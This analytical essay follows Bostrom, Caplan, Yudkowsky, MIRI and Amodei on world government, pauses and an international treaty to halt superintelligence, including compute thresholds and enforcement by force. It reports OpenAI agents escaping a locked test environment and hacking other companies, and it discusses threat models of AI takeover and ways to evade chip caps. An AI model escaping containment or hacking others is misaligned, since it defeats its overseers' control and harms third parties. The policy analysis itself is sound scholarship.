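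Bostrom wrote that, as far as the hypothesis was concerned, the global authority would not have to be democratic. A single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be sufficient. He also wrote that the hypothesis supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone opposes and to settle disputes that could devastate civilization. It gives no reason to create a world authority over ordinary trade or taxation.

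Bostrom argued against waiting until someone draws a black ball, because governments might then have only hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system would take years to build and a treaty perhaps decades to negotiate. He pointed out that the superpowers failed to abolish nuclear weapons even though everyone recognized the danger. One compromise would be to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom admitted that this creates a "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on. To reduce the risk, designers might require permission from several independent bodies before anyone could operate the system.

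He called all this a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that counts in their favor but that other reasons may outweigh. He declined to judge whether they would be good on balance, and said almost nothing about their drawbacks because he considered them well known. In the meantime, he suggested narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

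Critics have sometimes missed this qualification. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, called Bostrom's plan a "one-size-fits-all antidote". A commenter replied that Bostrom had tied the strength of his argument to the probability of the hypothesis and had discussed the dangers of surveillance himself. The essay's author conceded that the wording was sloppy. Still, a government would need to know both how probable the hypothesis is and how often an authority with these powers would abuse them, and Bostrom left the second question to others.

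### The risk of permanent tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan had addressed that question eleven years earlier in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom and Cirkovic edited. Caplan argued that trying to protect humanity through world government might produce a worse catastrophe than the one it was meant to prevent.

Caplan began with how totalitarian regimes end. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while millions starved. The Soviet Union and China changed course only when leaders unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth came to power. He attributed much of these leaders' loss of faith to comparison with other countries. Senior officials were the people most likely to see foreign prosperity for themselves.

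A regime can protect its future leaders from such comparisons by closing its borders, as North Korea has done. But then it cannot borrow ideas from abroad, and its neighbors eventually become strong enough to overthrow it. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no freer country to envy and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

Technology could also help a dictatorship last. Caplan thought that better surveillance of the public would add little, since Soviet leaders after Stalin kept their country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He was more worried about brain scans or genetic tests that could identify skeptics inside the ruling party, and about medicine that kept a dictator alive indefinitely.

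Caplan then estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents remain free to choose | 3% |
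| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |

He did not claim that the numbers were exact, but we can infer from them how dangerous he thought unification could be. If a thousand-year tyranny is as bad as extinction, and unification causes the whole difference between 0.1% and 25%, world government would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points to be worth creating. The second assumption probably overstates the effect of unification, because a tyrant could also reduce the number of countries to one by conquering the rest.

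Caplan accepted that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil, but he doubted that people could recognize such cases. He drew from the history of totalitarianism the lesson that "moderation and inaction are underrated", and he feared that exaggerated warnings of doom would be used to justify world government. In a post on Econlib that August, he said that of all the dangers in the book, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause. He had never lost a night's sleep over his own scenario either. Someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone could therefore accept all of Caplan's reasoning about tyranny and still disagree with his conclusion.

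Bostrom answered Caplan in correspondence, which Caplan summarized in a footnote. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. He also thought that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subjugate the others. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might become later. He did not believe any country could keep a breakthrough to itself long enough to take over the world.

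The Soviet and Chinese cases support Caplan's account of why tyrannies fall, although North Korea has passed power from father to son twice without reform. They provide little evidence of how often a democratic federation turns into a tyranny, which the 25% estimate depends on. Caplan's view of how long a lead lasts is reasonable for inventions that rivals can copy in a few years. It would be less reassuring if an AI could improve itself quickly enough for a lead of months to be decisive.

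Hanson also worried that a world government might commit something like suicide. A single suicidal impulse can kill a person even after many good months, and a single disastrous decision by a world government might likewise destroy a united humanity, while a divided humanity could survive the ruin of one country. Readers of his blog replied that several governments may already be able to destroy everyone, in which case division gives humanity more chances to make a fatal choice. One added that a world government would have no enemy to deter and so would not need a doomsday weapon. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for mistakes whose effects stay within one country, such as a ruinous economic policy, and weakest for a pandemic or an uncontrollable AI.

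*Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that people harmed by a world government could not leave. The argument does not depend on attachment to the nation, and its author supports free trade and international migration. Bostrom had already suggested a partial answer in 2005, writing that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within it. People could then move between them, but only as long as the singleton allowed it, and a bad one would have good reason to stop them.

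Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, took a position between these two in *The Precipice* (2020). He thought a single world government could increase existential risk by leading to totalitarianism or permanently locking in bad values. He preferred the minimum of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone's future, and imagined a kind of constitution for humanity, backed by funding and enforcement. Countries would remain separate, so most of Caplan's safeguard would survive. But inspectors who can reliably find a hidden laboratory or data center need considerable power, so Ord's minimum might be large.

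Caplan's objection has since become part of the literature on existential risk. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites both his chapter and Ord's book.

### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom turned to the institutions that the Extropians had trusted most, companies and property rights. He proposed that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with at least human ability across a very wide range of tasks. People and governments all over the world would buy shares in these companies, and the host government would regulate them. He called this "basically the status quo", or rather an ideal that the status quo roughly approximates.

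In his fullest example, a single American company sells shares to private investors, pension funds and foreign states, including rivals of the United States. There is a high limit, such as 20%, on the share any one country may own. The American government promises not to nationalize the company or impose punitive taxes on it. The company also spreads its data centers over several countries, which could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises.

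Bostrom's main reason was that courts and governments already know how to protect property, while nobody has tested an institution designed for AGI. Wide ownership would give powerful people a personal interest in leaving the company alone. A rival such as China could also own part of the winner instead of racing against it.

Bostrom argued that this might be fairer than an American government project. He compared them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans make up about 4.2% of humanity, so if they shared the benefits of a national project equally and everyone else received nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimated that world stock ownership is slightly more equal, with a coefficient between 0.90 and 0.92.

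The comparison is better evidence about profits than about power. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others, which might go to the founders, carry a thousand. Millions of people could then own a company that a handful controlled. He wanted votes to be widely distributed too, but the property system does not ensure this.

Max More would have recognized the reliance on property but perhaps not the market, since in the version with one company, the government could subsidize it, exempt it from antitrust law and restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips. Bostrom also described a version with several competing companies, which is closer to current practice, and took no position on which was better. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the nonprofit research group Forethought, goes further toward central control. It proposes an international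 project with a monopoly on AGI, modeled on the satellite organization Intelsat and designed to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Bostrom doubted that current power-holders would support a fully international project or that governments could agree on one in time.

Bostrom had never endorsed world government all things considered, so the 2025 paper is not a recantation. He said that he did not hold the new proposal with great confidence either. He was also asking which arrangement for one invention governments and investors might accept, whereas in 2019 he had asked what could protect civilization from any dangerous invention.

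The company in Bostrom's example could still face a pause, because the American government would keep the power to block unsafe products and to stop work on more advanced AI models until the company met safety and security standards. Bostrom acknowledged that his model did little specifically to address an AI that tried to take over the world on its own initiative, but he thought the same was true of the alternatives. Supporters of a halt reply that a ban on building such an AI would address the problem directly.

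In a later working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered when to build superintelligence from the standpoint of people alive now. He compared building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since without it everyone now living can expect to die of ageing or disease. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warned that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. In 2000, More had blamed Joy for ignoring the people whom new medicine might save, and Bostrom's analysis took such people into account.

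## How the founders of Friendly AI came to demand a global halt

Yudkowsky took more than twenty years to go from opposing any law on AI to demanding a global one. The Singularity Institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, changed its position with him. He is the clearest case of an Extropian who changed his mind, although some colleagues who changed theirs with him had joined the institute long after the Extropian debates.

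### An early plan to control chips

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called the institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error. He expected companies to build AIs that sought profit and governments to build AIs that sought military power, and he thought only a strong public movement for regulation could stop them. Yudkowsky (2003) replied that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was people doing it by accident. He still thought that no guidelines could make a project safe unless its researchers already understood the problem.

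Later that month he challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would make a safe outcome more likely. He said no previous advocate of regulation had been able to do so. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) proposed a rule for any machine that could learn and could perform more than about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only goal, and would recognize happiness from people's faces, voices and body language.

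Hibbard had also considered enforcement. Chips were everywhere, but few factories could make them, so governments could require manufacturers to build in a mechanism that stopped powerful chips from working in large clusters without an inspection certificate. Alternatively, they could restrict sales of those chips to inspected computing centers. Treaties would extend the system to other countries, with inspectors modeled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

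Yudkowsky attacked the goal of Hibbard's design, writing in a passage that Hibbard quoted that an AI built to produce happy faces could meet that goal with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Yudkowsky (2003) also thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He said he did not tend to seek regulations, but that if he did, he would prohibit Hibbard's design.

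The objection to the goal is strong, but it does not affect the enforcement plan. MIRI now wants a similar plan, which would gather the specialized chips in a limited number of datacenters under international supervision. Hibbard's threshold has held up less well, because a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

### From research to despair

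Around 2016 Yudkowsky still thought that laws could do little about AI. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan asked him what he would do as king of the world. Most of his answer fit libertarian views. He wanted an unemployed person to be able to drive someone to work for five dollars without losing benefits or needing a business license. But he said he was "not an absolute libertarian", because not everything he wanted involved repealing laws.

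He imagined a well-paid AI research project on an island, where people could share ideas without publishing them. He did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". He also told Horgan that AI was a software problem, and someone who believes that will expect hardware controls to achieve little.

MIRI's *Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) recounts that the organization's founders set out in 2000 to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. They abandoned that assumption, and MIRI came to rely on research into making AI safe, or "alignment". In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". A year later Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way to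 fix it through hard work alone.

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced, only partly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". A reader's response, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, took him to mean that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximize the log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of the odds counts equally.

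Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and that a treaty with a 1% chance of success would guarantee it. Attempting the treaty raises the total chance to

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199, or about 2%.

On the logarithmic scale, this gain is as large as a rise from a one-in-three chance to an even one. The calculation assumes that a failed attempt does no harm, which Yudkowsky had denied in 2001. Someone who accepts the assumption can campaign hard for a policy they expect to fail.

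### The TIME article

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought a pause would be better than nothing, but he did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. On 29 March TIME published his response, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He thought learning to build one safely could easily take thirty years.

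Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power in any training run and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, other countries should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

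Critics often misquote this sentence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) complained that they had quoted him as calling for "bombing datacenters" or "nuking datacenters". Neither phrase is in the original article. He was describing what states should do as a last resort to enforce an international moratorium, and he meant conventional weapons.

The nuclear version probably comes from another passage, where he wanted nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. Two days after publication, he explained that he meant the risk of nuclear retaliation after an airstrike. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

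Yudkowsky's proposal is radical even when described accurately. The target of a strike could be a country that had never agreed to the moratorium, and he ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He acknowledged that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned that strike, so it shows that a state may carry out such an attack but not that other states will consider it lawful.

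Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his proposal. He wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options and that he expected everyone to die.

### MIRI turns to governments

According to MIRI, the article was TIME's most visited page for a week. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy noted that it had come up at a White House press briefing. MIRI had not expected the public or policymakers to be so receptive. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum on AI that year. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking attendees how likely they thought AI was to cause doomsday.

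In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward superhuman AI until people understood the technology far better. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. MIRI thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan it knew of. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the change as greater pessimism about alignment combined with more hope, "relatively speaking", for an agreement between governments.

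Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the priorities, writing in a footnote to the announcement that research was the institute's greater advantage. She expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years.

MIRI (2024) set out the campaign that May in its *2024 Communications Strategy*. MIRI planned to state its full demand bluntly, because it feared that ordinary political bargaining would reduce any law to an ineffective compromise. It wanted to reach policymakers first, but also the public, since elected politicians want to please their constituents. Among other projects, it was considering a short book for general readers.

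Yudkowsky and Soares published that book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. They argued that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, and they called for an international ban. Most of the political argument is in the title. In 2001 Yudkowsky had wanted careful people to build AI first. If everyone dies no matter who builds it, helping a favored company or country win is pointless, and a ban in one country does not protect even its own citizens. Rival governments would also share an interest in stopping. But a government that thinks its own scientists could control a superintelligence has a reason to refuse, so the case for the ban depends on persuading governments that nobody yet knows how to control one.

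### What changed after 2001

The table compares the premises of *Creating Friendly AI* with what Yudkowsky and MIRI have said since 2023.

| View in 2001 | Later view | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Computers will improve until a lone hacker can build AI | Building advanced AI takes huge numbers of expensive chips that governments can track | The technology |
| The leading projects will have the brightest researchers, who are the most likely to make AI safe | The industry selects leaders who do not see the difficulties | His opinion of the people in charge |
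| Safety will take at most a tenth of the effort | Safety may take decades, and the first serious failure may kill everyone | His estimate of the problem |
| Congress would pass unworkable rules | Some politicians respond sensibly to arguments | His experience of politics |
| Countries cannot give up AI, since they cannot even give up nuclear weapons | Countries can restrain AI, since they have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons | His reading of the same history |
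| A safe superintelligence would be enormously good | The same | Nothing |

The change in the technology is the easiest to verify. In 2026 Yudkowsky called chips the limiting resource for AI and pointed out that Nvidia, which makes most of them, was worth $4.5 trillion. But chips may not remain the limiting resource. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, which is why he wanted the cap on training runs to fall over time. If it eventually had to fall to the level of ordinary computers, his old objection about the hacker in a basement would apply again.

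In 2001 Yudkowsky described circumstances in which his trust in the leading projects would be misplaced. If differences in funding came to matter much more than differences in intelligence, safety would depend on how widely AI researchers accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. If there were a great excess of computing power, he wrote, humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects "but not a hundred". Funding now matters a great deal, and researchers have no accepted theory of how to make a superintelligence safe.

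His low opinion of the industry's leaders is more personal. His main example is Elon Musk's plan to build a superintelligence that values truth and would therefore keep humans alive to produce more of it. Yet his argument for a law does not depend on the leaders being foolish. He predicted that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided to shut the lab down, Google would replace him.

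MIRI's pessimism about alignment comes partly from its own failures, which are limited evidence about what others might achieve. A commenter on the 2024 announcement estimated that only ten or twenty people had tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that it was unnecessary. A supporter of a halt can answer that a breakthrough might come, but nobody should build superintelligence before it does. Another commenter, who defended MIRI's strategy, admitted that without the pessimism about alignment they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

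There is less evidence about politicians. Yudkowsky told some people who proposed a national ban on new datacenters that a superintelligence in another country could kill Americans just as easily. They later added a restriction on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. He was amazed that his words might have had any effect, and wrote that politicians were sometimes much more sensible than "angry libertarian literature" had led him to believe. But the change was to a proposal, not a law, and MIRI's fear of ineffective compromises resembles his 2001 prediction about Congress. He also now asks less of legislators, who can vote for a ban without understanding any theory of Friendliness.

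No new fact explains Yudkowsky's change of mind about nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had been in force since 1970, so he could have cited it in 2001. In 2026 he pointed out that many people in the 1940s and 1950s had wrongly expected every country to acquire the bomb unless a world dictatorship prevented it. This is a good reply to the claim that only a global tyranny could control AI, but it is weaker evidence that a ban would work. Nuclear controls have been useful even though several countries evaded them, while Yudkowsky thinks a single unmonitored datacenter could end the world.

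Yudkowsky's hopes for the future have changed least. MIRI still thinks it would be tragic if humanity never built superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time gained by a halt to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by mind uploading, and then leave alignment to the enhanced people. Eugen Leitl had asked for time for much the same reason in 2001. Yudkowsky also still opposes much ordinary regulation. If a product endangers only willing customers, he would normally let them and the company decide.

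### The argument about force

Yudkowsky's view of state force changed. He wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, head of OpenAI. It opens with humorist P.J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head, because a person who refuses to pay and then tries to escape from jail will be shot. As a child, Yudkowsky took this to mean that government is violence. He still concedes that his proposed treaty is "an invocation of force".

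But Yudkowsky now distinguishes the force of a well-run state from what people ordinarily call violence. The state's force comes from a small number of known sources, and most people can learn the rules and avoid it. A taxpayer knows she won't be shot if she pays. Nobody can plan around bandits or vigilantes in the same way. He wants force against AI developers to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

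A libertarian can reply that a gangster who collects the same payment every Friday is also predictable, and that shopkeepers can avoid a beating by paying him. Predictability makes extortion easier to live with without making it just. Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He says predictable force can be terribly unjust, and gives the example of a peasant who must hand over two-thirds of his harvest for little in return. He adds that most ordinary people, unlike political philosophers, see a moral difference between taxation and banditry. Their reaction is a good reason to prefer law to banditry, but it cannot show that a particular law is justified.

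The case for the treaty therefore has to rest on the danger. Most libertarians allow force against someone who is about to kill other people. If building a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, they can support stopping it as defense of others, without a special theory of law. If the danger is remote, enforcing the treaty means threatening peaceful owners of computer chips, and clear rules do not remove that objection. For risks between these extremes, libertarians do not agree on how large the risk must be before someone may use force against people who have not yet harmed anyone.

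The distinction works better against another charge, that anyone who expects AI to kill everyone must favor attacks on AI companies. Yudkowsky argued that such attacks would fail, frighten people and discredit the cause. He said that if one company disappeared, others would buy its chips. Stopping 5% of AI research would only delay extinction slightly, so force has to apply everywhere, which only states acting together can arrange. One commenter thought he was too dismissive of local legal measures, since closing a leading laboratory might gain months for legislation or safety research. Yudkowsky would have to grant that gaining time has some value, because that is the purpose of his treaty.

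Yudkowsky has changed the emphasis of his argument since 2023. In a note added to the TIME article, he wrote that threatening force without having to use it was "not very morally distinct" from using it. In 2026 he relied more on the hope that nobody would have to use force. If the note was right, even a treaty that every country obeyed would carry much of the moral burden of the airstrikes threatened to enforce it. He accepted that critics could argue the treaty did not justify that burden, and said he had been frank about it so that they could.

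The argument also assumes that the authorities follow their own rules. A Russian commenter on the essay found the distinction unintuitive because Russia has laws so broad that everyone breaks them, which lets officials punish whomever they like. A worldwide ban would need enforcement in such countries too.

Countries that refuse to sign pose another difficulty. Yudkowsky imagined North Korea stealing chips and building an unmonitored datacenter. The United States and China would warn North Korea to shut it down and, if diplomacy failed, would destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons despite the risk of nuclear retaliation. The warning would make the attack predictable and avoidable. But North Korea would face a rule that other countries had made without its consent, whereas citizens of a well-run state can usually vote against a law or challenge it in court.

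## What the proposed pauses and treaties would require

People who want to slow AI disagree about how much government force that would take. Some ask for a pause, a temporary stop to some AI development that companies might accept voluntarily. MIRI wants a halt, an indefinite ban on further advances that states would verify and back with sanctions or force. Other proposals fall between these, and several ask for a law without explaining how governments would enforce it.

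### Slowing down by agreement

The mildest proposal came from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask for a slowdown yet, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as preparation for one "if it ever becomes necessary". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

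The employees turned to the government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies to the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, who would do best by cooperating but each have a reason not to. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman then said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

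In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter that Yudkowsky declined to sign. It called for a six-month pause and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May, but no leading company paused.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared such research to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to help build its successors, and he feared that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents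 like OpenAI's, but more capable, might take over the whole internet.

He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they could check how a model was trained as well as how it behaved. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

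Even the second step may require government action. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A libertarian could support an exemption from that law, since it would let companies agree voluntarily. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also asked for legislation. His outline for a law included compulsory risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement.

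Amodei, who trained as a biologist and moved into AI only in 2014, is not a former Extropian. He has changed his mind about speed, but he still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that companies can build AI safely, that its benefits will be great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

One of his arguments for pacing could also support a halt. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into what goes wrong when people build AI. If so, researchers could study them for years without training anything more powerful. His case for continuing therefore depends on his other reasons, especially the fear of authoritarian states. A treaty that bound those states would partly address that fear.

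### Prohibitions without a plan of enforcement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and stronger statement, whose signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Unlike the 2023 pause, which would have ended on a set date, the prohibition would last until these conditions were met, so anyone who wanted to build superintelligence would first have to persuade scientists and the public. Max More's Proactionary Principle instead puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology.

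The statement gave governments no way to recognize a forbidden project. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had proposed one in November 2023, in a draft treaty for a global cap on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems. The treaty would ban any AI trained with more than an agreed number of FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

A cap on compute avoids Yudkowsky's old objection that no court could verify Friendliness, because an inspector only has to estimate how many operations a group of chips has performed. But a cap also forbids harmless large systems and permits harmful small ones.

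### How MIRI's agreement would work

MIRI developed this approach furthest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the text of a fifteen-article treaty, with a commentary on each article. MIRI's *Summary* gives the main provisions.

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. The two would initially make up an Executive Council that decides unanimously. A technical body under the Council would employ the inspectors and could revise most definitions, though either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change an important threshold for up to thirty days without asking the Council.

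The rules for training depend on the size of the run.

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train an AI without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run. The technical body can pause it.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train an AI at all. For post-training, in which developers train an existing model further, the limit is 10²³.

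These limits are strict. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and about thirty models had passed that level by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a downloadable Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Under the agreement, people could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale. A university in Brazil might need the consent of American and Chinese officials to train even a much smaller model.

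Governments could enforce these rules by controlling hardware. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to move to a supervised site. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about that size. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and intelligence services. Inspectors would also monitor the few factories that make new chips.

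### What sixteen chips can do

Suppose that a developer uses all sixteen chips the law allows outside supervision, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that they do useful work 40% of the time, because chips often have to wait for data. Their combined speed is

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

At that rate they reach 10²² FLOP in about 1.56 million seconds, or 18 days. In a faster case, the developer uses less precise arithmetic, which doubles each chip's speed, and keeps the chips busy 50% of the time.

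| Size of run | What the agreement requires | Time at 40% use | Time in the faster case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring above this level | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | No post-training above this level | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training above this level | 5 years | 2 years |

A training run on sixteen hidden chips could therefore cross the monitoring threshold within weeks, but it would take years to reach the threshold for the outright ban. The limit on cluster size mainly helps enforce the ban. For runs below the ban's threshold, inspectors would depend more on honest reporting and informants.

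A cheat could get more computing power by combining clusters. One hundred groups of sixteen chips, which would cost about $50 million, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if they could work together over the internet without losing speed. This is one reason the agreement restricts research into training an AI across many separate locations.

Better algorithms would weaken the limits even if nobody cheated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. A run of 10²² FLOP, which sixteen chips could complete in 18 days, could then produce an AI as capable as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces now. A single invention can also reduce the requirement suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about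 sevenfold.

### Research, inspection and force

The agreement would ban or control research into more efficient AI chips and into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scientists could still develop AI for narrow purposes such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they consider it necessary because dangerous AI would otherwise eventually run on household computers, which they doubt anyone could or should monitor.

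The plan is meant to avoid surveillance of the whole public, which would resemble Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. Officials would instead monitor chips and a small profession, since by the plan's estimate only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. They would interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers. Still, an international body of specialists would decide which ideas people may pursue, a power that More thought no group of experts could use well.

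Members could request inspections at short notice, and a government accused of cheating would have five days to answer. According to MIRI, the Executive Council must approve these inspections unanimously. If that rule applies to inspections on members' own territory, the United States and China could each block an inspection at home. They would then have to monitor each other mostly through their own intelligence services, which the agreement commits both countries to using.

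If a country appeared to be building superintelligence, treaty members could cut off trade, seize assets and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could launch a cyberattack or armed attack on the facility, whether or not the country had signed the treaty. They would have to explain publicly why they had acted, limit harm to bystanders and stop once the project stopped. The Council would review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate, so the two strongest members would also judge each other's attacks.

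A country could withdraw from MIRI's draft treaty with twelve months' notice. During that year, it would have to cooperate while the other members made sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which MIRI modeled much of its draft, requires only three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. A country that left MIRI's treaty would lose its AI chips, and members would refuse to sell it more. Yudkowsky's Sysop would have limited the right to leave for a similar reason.

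The agreement has no end date. Its drafters suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after researchers have had years of success solving alignment problems and agree on which methods work. They expect this could take decades.

### The dispute over a pause

Many people who fear advanced AI opposed a pause from the start. Stein-Perlman (2023) shared the proposal for a six-month pause in *FLI open letter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The Forum held a debate on pausing that September.

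Nora Belrose, who studies how language models work internally, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would create a hardware "overhang". Chips would keep improving and accumulating, and developers could use them all at once when the pause ended. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for the largest training runs was growing four to five times a year. If compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year and chips kept accumulating, the first training run after a six-month pause would use twice as much compute as the last one before it, and the first after a two-year pause would use sixteen times as much. Society would then face a sudden increase that might otherwise have been gradual.

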